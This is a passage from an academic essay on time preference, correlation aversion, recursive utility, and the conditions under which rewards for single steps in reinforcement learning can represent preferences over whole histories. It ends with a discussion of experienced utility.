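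One can argue that this attitude is a mistake. Her prospects can be put in a table with a row for each year and a column for each way a fair coin might land. It seems reasonable that her ranking of the histories in the heads column shouldn't depend on what she would have got on tails. It may also seem reasonable that her ranking of the prospects in the year 2 row shouldn't depend on the year 1 row. As with goods and periods earlier, the result of Mongin and Pivato then implies that any continuous ranking can be represented by a sum with one term for each cell. They apply it mainly to tables of people and states of the world, as in Harsanyi's theorem about social choice, but the mathematics is the same for years. Given such a sum, she must be indifferent between A and B if she doesn't care about heads and tails for their own sake.

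A correlation-averse person can reply that she accepts the condition on columns but rejects the one on rows. If year 1 is good on heads, she wants year 2 to be good on tails, and vice versa. Her preferences about year 2's prospects reverse like those of the diner who wanted whichever dish she hadn't just eaten. She isn't inconsistent, because she wants to avoid a history that is bad throughout, and whether a prospect for year 2 helps with this depends on year 1. Her additive ranking of histories that are certain doesn't commit her to the row condition either, because those histories contain no risks to spread.

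Many people seem to have this attitude. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 413 adults sampled to represent the Danish population. Each person made 40 choices between pairs of lotteries that paid out on two dates, from two weeks to a year apart. In one version, the first lottery paid 3,850 kroner on one date and 100 on the other, and chance decided the order. The second paid 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 on both. The same people also chose between ordinary lotteries and between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, because estimating correlation aversion requires knowing how someone feels about risk and delay.

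The researchers assumed that φ raises the discounted sum to the power 1 − η and divides by 1 − η. Stage utilities add if η = 0, and η = 0.5 corresponds to the square root. They estimated η at 0.32, which is significantly above 0. They then calculated the risk premium, which is how much of the expected money people would give up to avoid the risk, for a gamble with an even chance of paying 3,850 kroner twice or 100 kroner twice. The expected total is 3,950 kroner, and the premium was 1,522. Setting η to 0 and keeping the other estimates the same reduces the premium to 910 kroner, so correlation aversion accounts for 612. When they re-estimated everything assuming additivity, the annual discount rate fell from 11.4 to 7.7 per cent. Wrongly assuming that stage utilities add can therefore also distort estimates of how patient people are.

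However, people can save these payments. Someone who puts both payments in the bank will have about 3,950 kroner from the first lottery whichever way it turns out, but either 7,700 or 200 from the second. She could prefer the first lottery just because she dislikes risk to her savings, even if the utilities of her years add up exactly. Andersen and colleagues assume that people can't freely move the payments between dates. This assumption seems safer for someone who lives from payday to payday than for someone with a savings account.

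Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured the attitude without assuming a formula for utility. They offered 256 students a lottery between €5 and €10 that paid out twice. It had three versions, in which the second payment always matched the first, was always the other amount, or was independent of it. The students valued each version separately, by choosing between it and a list of certain amounts paid today. On average, they valued opposite payments more than matching ones, by 5.6 to 8 per cent of the value of the independent version, depending on the payment dates.

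The students' attitudes to correlation varied widely. Across the comparisons, 31 to 39 per cent of the students were correlation averse, 31 to 46 per cent were neutral, and 21 to 31 per cent preferred more correlation. Most also violated expected utility. The independent version gives each of the four possible pairs of payments a chance of one quarter, so it is an even mixture of the matching and opposite versions. Under expected utility, its value must be halfway between theirs, whatever the shape of φ. Anyone who prefers opposite to independent payments must therefore also prefer independent to matching ones. Only 32 to 42 per cent of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons.

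This might be partly due to careless answers. The value a student gives to the independent version enters both comparisons, but in opposite directions, so if she overstates it, she looks more averse in one and less averse in the other. The two measures were negatively correlated, as we would expect from such errors. The average preference for opposite over matching payments doesn't have this problem. *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (2024), which tests whether choices are consistent with broad classes of utility functions, also finds widespread violations of correlation neutrality and strong evidence of correlation aversion.

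### Risk aversion and substitution over time

Economists had another reason to give up additivity. Their standard model, discounted expected utility, takes the expected value of a discounted sum of stage utilities. The curvature of u then has to represent both how much a person dislikes risk within a year and how much she dislikes ups and downs from year to year, even predictable ones.

Suppose her stage utility is u(x) = −1/x, where x is what she spends in a year, and ignore discounting. If she has an even chance of spending £20,000 or £60,000 next year, a certain £30,000 is exactly as good, because 1/30 is the average of 1/20 and 1/60. If she will instead spend £20,000 one year and £60,000 the next for certain, a steady £30,000 a year is exactly as good, because it solves the same equation. So she can't dislike the gamble more or less than the fluctuation.

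Economists usually measure the first attitude by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 2 for this curve. They measure the second by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the percentage by which she shifts her spending towards one year, relative to another, when spending in that year becomes 1 per cent cheaper. In discounted expected utility with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, the elasticity is 1 divided by that coefficient, so here it is ½. According to Andersen and colleagues, this causes a problem because people seem reluctant to move consumption between periods. That suggests a low elasticity, which in this model implies absurdly high risk aversion.

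Applying a curved φ to the sum breaks the link, since φ changes her attitude to risk but not her ranking of histories that are certain. It also makes her attitude to future risks depend on how life has gone so far. The person who takes square roots valued a coin toss over year 2 at 2.5 after a bad first year and at 4.57 after a good one. She can keep track of this dependence with a running total of her past stage utilities. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the general version, in which a person groups all the pasts that would lead her to evaluate every possible continuation in the same way. She needs to remember only which group her past belongs to, which may be much less than the past itself.

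We also cannot combine the two attitudes freely. Rossman and Selden consider someone whose elasticity between this year and next is 1/3 and whose relative risk aversion about next year is 2 when she consumes 10,000 this year. Neither attitude is unusual. If a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents all her preferences, these facts also determine her attitude to risk when she consumes slightly more this year. At 11,000 this year and 22,400 next year, her relative risk aversion would then be −4.76, meaning she seeks risk.

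They call the missing condition coherence. Suppose she likes two gambles on next year's consumption equally. If this year's consumption is raised, and each prize in both gambles is lowered by just enough to keep each resulting history as good as it was before, coherence requires her to be indifferent between the new gambles too. Given their other assumptions, a global utility exists only if coherence holds, and someone with ordinary preferences about time and about risk can easily violate it.

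### Evaluating the future one step at a time

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a different kind of preference, which handles risk one period at a time and lets the person forget the past. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes a common version of it in roughly this way:

V_t = u(x_t) + ρ φ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})]).

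V_t is the value of everything from period t onwards, and E is the expected value. To calculate V_t, we apply φ to each value the future might have and take the expected value of the results. Applying the inverse function φ⁻¹ then gives the value of an equally good future without uncertainty. We discount this value by ρ and add period t's stage utility. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to discounted expected utility.

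Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave this idea its most widely used form in 1989. If J_t is the value of everything from period t onwards, measured on the same scale as consumption, then

J_t = [x_t^s + ρ M_t^s]^(1/s), with s = 1 − 1/ψ and
M_t = (E[J_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

Each parameter has its own job:

- ρ is the discount factor, as in a discounted sum.
- γ is her relative risk aversion. It appears only in M_t, the certain future that would be as good as the risky one.
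- ψ is her elasticity of intertemporal substitution. It determines how she trades today's consumption against M_t.

If ψ or γ equals 1, logarithms replace the powers. With γ = 2 and ψ = 2, the person in the earlier example would still exchange her gamble between £20,000 and £60,000 for a guaranteed £30,000. But she would now need a steady £37,300 a year to match £20,000 in one year and £60,000 in the next. If γ = 1/ψ, the powers cancel and we get discounted expected utility again.

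This separation also makes the person care when she learns things. Suppose φ is the square root, there is no discounting, year 1 is certain to be good, and whether year 2 is good depends on a coin toss. If the toss happens just before year 2, it is worth 2.5, as we saw, and the two years are worth 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If it happens before year 1, she faces an even chance of 20 or 10, which is worth about 14.57. She therefore prefers to know early, even if she can't use the information. With Epstein-Zin preferences, this happens whenever γ is greater than 1/ψ.

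She therefore no longer decides by the expected value of a global utility. The early toss and the late toss give the same histories with the same probabilities, so any function on histories has the same expected value for both.

Correlation between the years now also affects when she learns the outcomes. If one coin fixes both years, she knows everything after the first toss, whereas with a new toss each year she has to wait for the second result. Stanca describes this as a trade-off between information and hedging. In our example, a single toss for both years is worth 5, and separate tosses are worth 7.29 if she hears both results at the start but only 6.55 if she hears them year by year. The delay lowers the value by 0.74, but she still prefers separate tosses. Stanca proves that the same preference holds for anyone who prefers early information at every discount factor, provided that φ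 bends downwards and their relative risk aversion, as measured by φ, doesn't fall as the value at stake rises. Epstein-Zin preferences meet this condition.

A more serious objection is that recursion can lead her to choose a plan that turns out worse whatever happens. In one plan, year 1 is worth 10, and a coin toss before year 2 makes that year worth 10 or 0. In the other, year 1 is worth 0, and the same toss makes year 2 worth 19 or 9. The first plan totals 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and the second totals 19 and 9. But the recursive formula gives the first plan 12.5 and the second about 13.54, so she chooses the second. Its year 2 values are both higher, and she minds the risk less because the square root curve is flatter there.

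An exponential φ avoids this, because adding the same amount to every prize doesn't change her attitude to the gamble. According to Haskell, Bommier and colleagues found in 2017 that ruling out such choices greatly restricts how a person can value risky futures. With an exponential φ and no discounting, the recursion reduces to Keeney and Raiffa's product, and she no longer cares how early she learns the outcomes.

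### The price of knowing sooner

Larry Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki asked in 2014 what share of her consumption, now and in every future period, someone with Epstein-Zin preferences would give up to learn next month how all the risks to that consumption will turn out. She couldn't use the knowledge to change anything. They call this share the timing premium. In models that economists use to explain share prices, with relative risk aversion of about 10 and an elasticity of about 1.5, the premium is roughly a quarter of her consumption or more.

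Few people would think that figure describes them. It arises because γ and ψ in the formula determine the value of early information as well as risk aversion and substitution. An economist who raises γ to explain why investors demand such high returns on shares also raises the amount those investors would pay for useless news.

Stanca applies a similar check to correlation, asking what fraction of their wealth people would give up to remove all persistence from the growth of their consumption. He argues from experimental evidence that the usual parameters also make this fraction unreasonably high. To address this, he proposes a φ with an extra parameter that partly separates risk aversion from the taste for early information. This φ can produce about as much correlation aversion as the standard model does, but with less risk aversion.

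There is a little direct evidence on whether it matters when people learn the outcome. Rohde and Yu told half of their students the results of the lotteries at the end of the session, and the other half only when the payments arrived. The two groups didn't value the lotteries differently. Early news should have been more attractive because the students could use it to plan their spending, but with a few euros at stake they had little reason to care. When more is at stake, such as how the next forty years will go, some people might well pay to find out early and others might pay to avoid finding out.

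## When can rewards for single steps stand for a preference over whole histories?

The sum of the rewards for single steps represents a person's preferences over whole histories only if the difference in value between two possible futures stays the same whatever came before them. Even then, the reward for one step may not express a preference about that step, because very different rewards can lead to the same choices.

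In most of the examples so far, any outcome in one period could follow any outcome in the period before. In many other problems, such as chess, the current position limits which moves are possible, and each move changes which moves are possible next. Computer scientists describe such problems with states, such as positions on the board, and actions. The present state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. We call each transition from one state to the next a step. A history is then a chain of steps, each beginning where the previous one ended. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that this requirement rules out many combinations of steps, so they need stronger axioms than those used in the older theorems about sums.

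A reward is a number attached to a step. Suppose a building has 20 rooms with two exits each, which makes 40 possible steps. From any given room, there are more than a billion walks of 30 steps. If someone always prefers the walk whose rewards have the larger sum, 40 numbers are enough to describe all their preferences between these walks.

In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to collect as much total reward as they can. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by goals and purposes.

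If goals are preferences between lotteries over histories, and these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, one version of the reward hypothesis is trivially true. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) observes that we can let the reward for a step be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history. But the same step can then have a different reward after every past, so the rewards are no simpler to specify than the utilities of whole histories. The interesting version requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the step itself.

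### Ignoring how one got there

The traveller's path forks, rejoins and forks again. Suppose she prefers the upper road at the first fork if her trip ends where the roads rejoin, and the upper road at the second fork if her trip starts there. She can still rank the four complete trips in any order without violating the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom they call memorylessness. If two lotteries over futures start from the same state, putting the same past before both doesn't change which one she prefers. She must then prefer the upper road at the second fork whichever road she took at the first. The axiom resembles Koopmans's stationarity but applies to lotteries.

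They prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if each step has a reward r and a positive multiplier m such that

u(step, rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(rest)

is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for them, with the empty history at 0. The main part of the proof goes as follows.

1. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives us a utility function u on histories. We shift it so that the empty history, in which nothing happens, has a utility of 0.
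2. Choose a step and consider all lotteries over futures that begin where it ends. We can score each lottery by its own expected utility, or by its expected utility when the step comes first.
3. By memorylessness, both scores rank these lotteries in the same way.
4. Since a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is unique up to scale and a constant, we must be able to turn one score into the other by multiplying by a positive number m and adding a number r. Both numbers depend only on the chosen step.
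5. If nothing follows the step, u(rest) is 0, so r is the utility of taking the step and then stopping.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives a three-step history the value r_1 + m_1 r_2 + m_1 m_2 r_3. Ordinary discounting is the special case in which every step has the same multiplier, below 1.

Suppose the upper road at the first fork is beautiful but exhausting, with a reward of 4 and a multiplier of 0.2. The lower road has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 1. At the second fork, the upper road is worth 5 and the lower road 4.

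| First road | Second road | Utility with multipliers | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Upper | 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 | 9 |
| Upper | Lower | 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 | 8 |
| Lower | Upper | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| Lower | Lower | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 |

When she reaches the second fork, she can choose the upper road without remembering how she got there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, provided the long-run values exist, someone with memoryless preferences always has a best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that requires no memory of the past. But she prefers taking the lower road twice to taking the upper road twice, even though the upper road has the higher reward at both forks. The rewards of 4 and 3 express only her preference between trips that stop where the roads rejoin.

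Multipliers can also express aversion to correlated outcomes. Keeney and Raiffa's formula a + b + kab equals a + (1 + ka)b, where a is the reward and 1 + ka is the multiplier. If k is −½, a good year worth 1 halves the value of what follows, while a bad year worth 0 leaves it unchanged. But if a person takes the square root of her total, her attitude to risks in the second year depends on how the first year went. If a good and a bad first year lead to the same state, this dependence violates memorylessness, and no multipliers can represent her preferences.

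### When rewards simply add up

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get rid of the multipliers by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose someone compares two lotteries that both begin with the same past if a coin lands heads. Additivity requires that her preference stay the same if this past is replaced in both lotteries with another that ends in the same state, even if the lotteries differ on tails. Her preference can depend on whether a gain on heads outweighs a loss on tails, so additivity constrains how much better one future is than another, as well as which is better.

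We can use this to show that every multiplier must be 1. Take a step and a future that could follow it. Getting the future on heads and nothing on tails is as good as getting nothing on heads and the future on tails. Additivity allows us to put the step in front of whatever happens on heads. She must therefore be indifferent between

- an even chance of the step followed by the future, or nothing, and
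- an even chance of the step alone, or the future alone.

So ½[r + m u(future)] = ½[r + u(future)], and m is 1 unless every possible future is worth 0, in which case we can set m to 1. As with additive independence, she can't care whether good things come together or separately. The traveller must now rank taking the upper road twice above taking the lower road twice.

Some goals depend only on where a history ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess and tennis, in contrast to diving and figure skating, where it matters how people perform. For such goals they propose a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness. It allows us to replace whole routes, and even their starting points, in one branch of both lotteries, as long as the chances of ending in each state stay the same. If every state is reachable from some starting state, the utility of a history must then be

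u(history) = φ(last state) − φ(first state),

where φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. To construct it, we choose any value for the starting state and add the utility of any route from there to each other state. The choice of route doesn't matter, because all routes between the same two states are equally good. The traveller would no longer care which road she took at the first fork. The chess player from the first section satisfies this axiom if she only wants to win, but not if she also enjoys an unfamiliar position along the way.

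### Discounting that depends on the step

Bowling and colleagues use a single condition that determines the multiplier directly. For each step there must be a number m between 0 and 1 such that putting the step before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by m. They express this as an indifference between lotteries, so it doesn't presuppose utilities. When m is 1, the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of the step followed by A, or B alone. The second gives an even chance of the step followed by B, or A alone. The step is equally likely in both, and she mustn't mind which future it delays.

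The condition also covers goals that end at some point, since a multiplier of 0 makes everything after the step irrelevant. If m can be any positive number, the condition is equivalent to memorylessness, and if m must be 1, it is equivalent to additivity. On their interpretation, the reward hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the preferences that satisfy this condition and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

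A constant discount factor would be simpler, but it excludes some preferences that seem reasonable. In an example from Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The plans have these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
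| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump down now | 80 |
| From the middle path, jump down after one more step | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice now | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice after one more step | 60 |

Suppose the discount factor ρ is constant. One step on the middle path followed by a plan worth 80 is worth 70 in total, so the step's reward must be 70 − 80ρ. In the same way, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70ρ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10ρ, which is positive for every ρ below 1. In this model, staying on the middle path forever is therefore better than staying on the high path forever. If ρ is 0.9, for example, the model gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, but their actual utilities are 0 and 50.

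Using a different multiplier for each path solves the problem. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and delaying the double jump by one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 work for the middle path.

Pitis derives such multipliers from preferences between prospects, each of which combines a state with a policy to follow from there. He uses prospects rather than finished histories because a history doesn't show the risks the agent ran but escaped. His multipliers can exceed 1. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein ruled this out in earlier derivations by requiring a bounded utility for every imaginable history, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that a chess program needn't evaluate an endless repetition of one opening move, which can never happen.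 In one of his examples, a step on the high path has a multiplier of 1.2, but the agent slips to the middle path half the time. Trying to stay on the high path is then worth 182.5, although the discounted rewards would grow without limit if the agent never slipped.

He also proves that for any constant ρ below 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the best policy and its first actions their true values. In the cliff example, the rewards for ρ = 0.9 correctly give the highest value to jumping to the low path at once. But they reverse the order of staying on the high path and staying on the middle one. The reversal matters if the agent never finds the best policy and has to choose between worse ones.

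### A task that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent passes through two states, with the same two actions available in each, and must use both actions. Suppose, for example, that a robot passes through two rooms and can switch on a red or a blue lamp in each, and its designer wants it to use both colours. Let R_1 and B_1 be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R_2 and B_2 the rewards in the second.

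The two acceptable histories have totals R_1 + B_2 and B_1 + R_2, and the two unacceptable ones have totals R_1 + R_2 and B_1 + B_2. Each pair of totals adds up to R_1 + B_1 + R_2 + B_2, so the acceptable histories can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies R_2 and B_2 by the same number.

Positive multipliers don't help either, because the designer prefers blue in the second room after red, and red after blue, which violates memorylessness. These preferences resemble those of the diner who wanted whichever dish she hadn't had the night before.

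We can easily get the robot to do one acceptable thing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can reward any fixed policy by giving 1 for each action it recommends and −1 for every other action. The robot would then reliably switch on red, then blue. But these rewards misrepresent the designer's preferences, since blue, then red would be just as good to her.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

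Other goals conflict with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one expected total while keeping another above a limit. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest expected profit among plans with an expected safety score of at least 0. It prefers plan A, with profit 2 and safety 1, to plan B, with profit 5 and safety −1. If we mix each plan, with equal probability, with a third plan that has profit 0 and safety 3, both mixtures are safe enough, and the firm prefers the one containing B because its expected profit is higher. This reversal violates independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding incomparable goals. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and isn't indifferent between them, violates completeness.

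### How much of the past to remember

Rewards for single steps can express the robot's task if the state in the second room includes the colour of the first lamp. The designer can then reward blue after red and red after blue. As with coffee and tea, though, we don't want to put the entire past into every state.

Here we can use Haskell's idea of grouping pasts that lead a person to evaluate the future in the same way. For a problem with finitely many periods, we can merge two pasts if they meet three conditions:

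- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between facing any given plan after one past and facing it after the other.
- The pasts still qualify for merging after any step that we add to both.

If only future drinks count for the coffee and tea drinker, we can merge all pasts that end in the same drink. This leaves two groups, no matter how many days have passed.

Given Haskell's axioms, we can't evaluate plans step by step with any smaller memory. Under some further conditions, we can find the best plan by working backwards from the last period, using the merged pasts as states instead of doing a separate calculation for every history. But the values needn't be sums of rewards, because his axioms allow more general ways of combining the present with the future and of evaluating risk.

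### Changing every reward without changing a choice

Suppose now that additivity holds. The reward for a step is then the utility of taking that step and stopping, so it seems to express a preference. But we can often change every reward without affecting what anyone should do.

Suppose a woman walks home from her office through either a park or a market. We assign a potential Φ of 2 to the office, 10 to the park, 3 to the market and 0 to her home. We then change each step's reward by adding the potential of the place where the step ends and subtracting the potential of the place where it starts.

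| Step | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to park | 1 | 10 − 2 | 9 |
| Park to home | 5 | 0 − 10 | −5 |
| Office to market | 4 | 3 − 2 | 5 |
| Market to home | 1 | 0 − 3 | −2 |

The total for the park route falls from 6 to 4, and the total for the market route falls from 5 to 3, so she should walk through the park in both cases. But the old reward for the first step is higher for the market, and the new one is higher for the park.

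Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this works in general. With a discount factor ρ, we add ρΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a history that passes through s_0, s_1, ..., s_n, the discounted additions are

[ρΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + ρ[ρΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + ρ^(n−1)[ρΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})].

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to ρ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). The first term is 0 if every history ends in a state whose potential is 0. If histories never end, it tends to 0 as n grows, provided ρ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, every policy's total reward falls by the same amount, Φ(s_0), so the best policy remains the best.

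This is called potential-based reward shaping. Programmers use it to guide a program towards a distant goal by rewarding signs of progress. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit assigned to a state. In the example, the woman receives credit when she arrives in the park and loses it when she leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by return, whereas Pitis's substitute rewards may preserve only the best policy.

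According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential-based changes to step rewards are the only ones, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, that preserve the best policies whatever the environment and the original rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that potentials can also vary with time. However, a 2015 method for turning any extra reward into a potential can change the best policy.

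Shaping doesn't change differences between complete plans that start from the same state, so the park route is better than the market route by 1 both before and after shaping. The woman's choice at the office therefore expresses a preference between two routes home, and we can't infer that preference from the rewards for the first steps. We also used shaping earlier, when we added 5 to Monday's coffee and subtracted 5 from whatever came after it on Tuesday. In that case, the potential was 5 for having just had coffee.

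Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that under additivity, the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. This is consistent with the example because their theorem concerns preferences over all finite histories, including those that stop halfway. With the old rewards, stopping at the market is worth 4 and stopping in the park is worth 1. With the new ones, the values are 5 and 9. Someone who always walks all the way home can accept both sets of rewards, but someone with a preference between stopping in these places can't, because the two sets rank them in opposite orders.

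Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that under additivity, her preferences about histories that start at the office determine her preferences about all the histories that can follow them, so we don't need to know how she ranks histories with different starting points. For example, the step from the park to her home must be worth 6 − 1 = 5, the value of the whole route minus the value of stopping in the park. We can only do this subtraction if stopping in the park has a value.

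If she does compare complete histories with different starting points, shaping can change her ranking of those too. It lowers the value of a walk by 2 if the walk starts at the office and by 10 if it starts in the park. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the value of all complete histories by the same amount only if all possible starting states have the same potential. If the starting state is random, shaping still lowers every policy's expected value by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

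Without discounting, the additions are exactly the rewards of someone with path-oblivious preferences, who is indifferent between all routes with the same start and end. Adding her rewards to another person's therefore can't change which of these routes is best.

A single step's reward therefore expresses a preference if the person has a view about stopping right after that step. Such a view is easy to imagine on a walk, since she could stop and spend the afternoon in the park or at the market. It is harder to imagine when the steps are years of a life. Suppose Chinara, the would-be novelist, values having a finished book at 10 and the two years of writing it at 0. A life that stops after the first year contains no book, so that year gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 10. If we give a half-written book a potential of 5 and every way her life could end a potential of 0, both years get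 5. Both sets of rewards give her the same reasons to write, and we could tell which set is right only from a preference about dying with half a book.

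## Can a local utility measure something other than preference?

A local utility can measure how good or bad a moment feels, or how strongly a person values something at a given time. Feelings can in principle have a scale of their own, but people often don't choose according to it. How strongly someone values something is harder to separate from her preferences, and it may sometimes lack a precise scale.

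So far we have derived the numbers for single periods and steps from preferences between histories or lotteries. Those preferences did not always determine the numbers, as with the reward for Chinara's first year of writing. If the numbers measured something other than preference, we could look for them without asking how she feels about dying with her book half written.

### Two meanings of "utility"

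Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He has forgotten the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility, which represents his preferences, but the faulty one has a much lower experienced utility, which measures how he feels.

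The word "utility" has long been ambiguous. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, explains that it means usefulness in plain English, and that Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Broome's *Lessons from economics* distinguishes two meanings that economists now give the word, and using it for both leads to mistakes. Economic theory defines utility as the value of a function that represents someone's preferences. But when economists call a sum of people's utilities "utilitarian", they mean a sum of people's wellbeing, because that is what utilitarians add up.

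We could easily make such a mistake about the years of one life. Suppose a sum of stage utilities represents a doctor's preferences between careers, and a year in a war zone has a higher utility than the same year at home. We can't conclude that she would be better off in the war zone, because she may expect to be miserable there and prefer to go for the sake of the patients. Debreu's theorem gives us numbers that represent her preferences, whatever her reasons for them. Wellbeing may also include more than pleasant feelings, so a measure of her feelings might not be a measure of her wellbeing either.

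### The area under the curve

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously plots how much pleasure a person feels as a curve. The person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, with any area below the line counting as negative.

Kahneman and colleagues start from readings of this kind. The reading for a single moment is its moment utility, which they call instant utility. It measures how pleasant or unpleasant the moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Physical signs such as small facial movements can supplement the report. Moment utility is a stage utility for a very short period, but we don't find it by comparing histories.

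This helps with activities that affect each other. In one of their examples, someone can spend the afternoon taking a strenuous walk or reading, and which is better depends on whether she played tennis or sat at a computer in the morning. The activities aren't separable, but the morning matters because it changes how the walk feels, and the readings already include that change. If the walk feels like a 3 after tennis, we count it as a 3, and if it feels like a 7 after computer work, we count it as a 7.

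We can make any preferences separable by including the entire past in the description of each period, but separability then has no content. Moment utility avoids this problem because it requires two afternoons that feel the same to count the same, whatever came before them. Someone who thinks a pleasant afternoon is worth more if she has earned it would reject this requirement.

The readings need a fixed zero before we can use the area. In Debreu's sum, we could add a constant to any period's utilities without changing the ranking, because every history contained the same periods. But episodes can differ in length. Suppose a 60-minute film feels like a 1 throughout and a 20-minute film feels like a 4. The areas are 60 and 80, so the short film is better. If we add 2 to every reading, the areas become 180 and 120, and the long film is better.

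Kahneman and colleagues place the zero at experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They compare this with temperature. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer pail, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same though the water temperatures still differ, so we can use it to match readings from different occasions.

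The readings also need a common scale, so that a 4 means the same at every time we compare. The paper accepts that a common scale will probably fail across radically different situations, such as someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. This matters less when comparing two medical procedures than when comparing two whole lives.

### When total utility is an integral

Suppose we rank episodes by their total utility. Kahneman and colleagues show that this ranking matches an area if it is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies three conditions:

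- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising moment utility at any point never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of an episode with something that has a higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode.

There is then a function v, which never falls as moment utility rises and gives 0 to neutral moments, such that one episode ranks at least as high as another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

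∫ v(m(t)) dt.

Here m(t) is the moment utility at time t, and the integral runs from the start of the episode to its end. Conversely, any ranking by such an integral satisfies the conditions. The main part of the proof goes as follows.

1. Divide the longest possible episode into three or more equal parts, and consider episodes whose moment utility is constant within each part.
2. The third condition makes everything before a given point separable from everything after it, and vice versa. By Gorman's result, all sets of parts are then separable, so a sum V_1(m_1) + V_2(m_2) + ... represents the ranking. We can set every V to 0 at the neutral level.
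3. An hour at level 5 followed by a neutral hour is as good as a neutral hour followed by an hour at level 5, because each is as good as the hour at level 5 alone. The functions V_1, V_2 and so on must therefore all be the same.
4. If we make the parts shorter and shorter, continuity turns the sum into an integral.

The third step rules out discounting. Someone who discounts would reject the first condition, because a neutral hour at the start delays whatever comes after it. Kahneman and colleagues reply that people look ahead from a particular date when they make decisions, but an episode's total utility doesn't depend on when anyone evaluates it.

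We need the function v because the readings might show only which moments feel better than others and which feel neutral. Compare one minute at level 8 with three minutes at level 4. If v leaves the readings unchanged, the totals are 8 and 12. If v squares positive readings, the totals are 64 and 48, and the shorter episode is better. We therefore have to judge how much extra time makes up for lower intensity.

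A fourth condition gets rid of v. If we raise moment utility by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes, their ranking must not change. Take two copies of an episode that has level x in its first half and is neutral in its second. Raise the second half of one copy by e, and the first half of the other copy by e. The copies must still be equally good, so

v(x) + v(e) = v(x + e).

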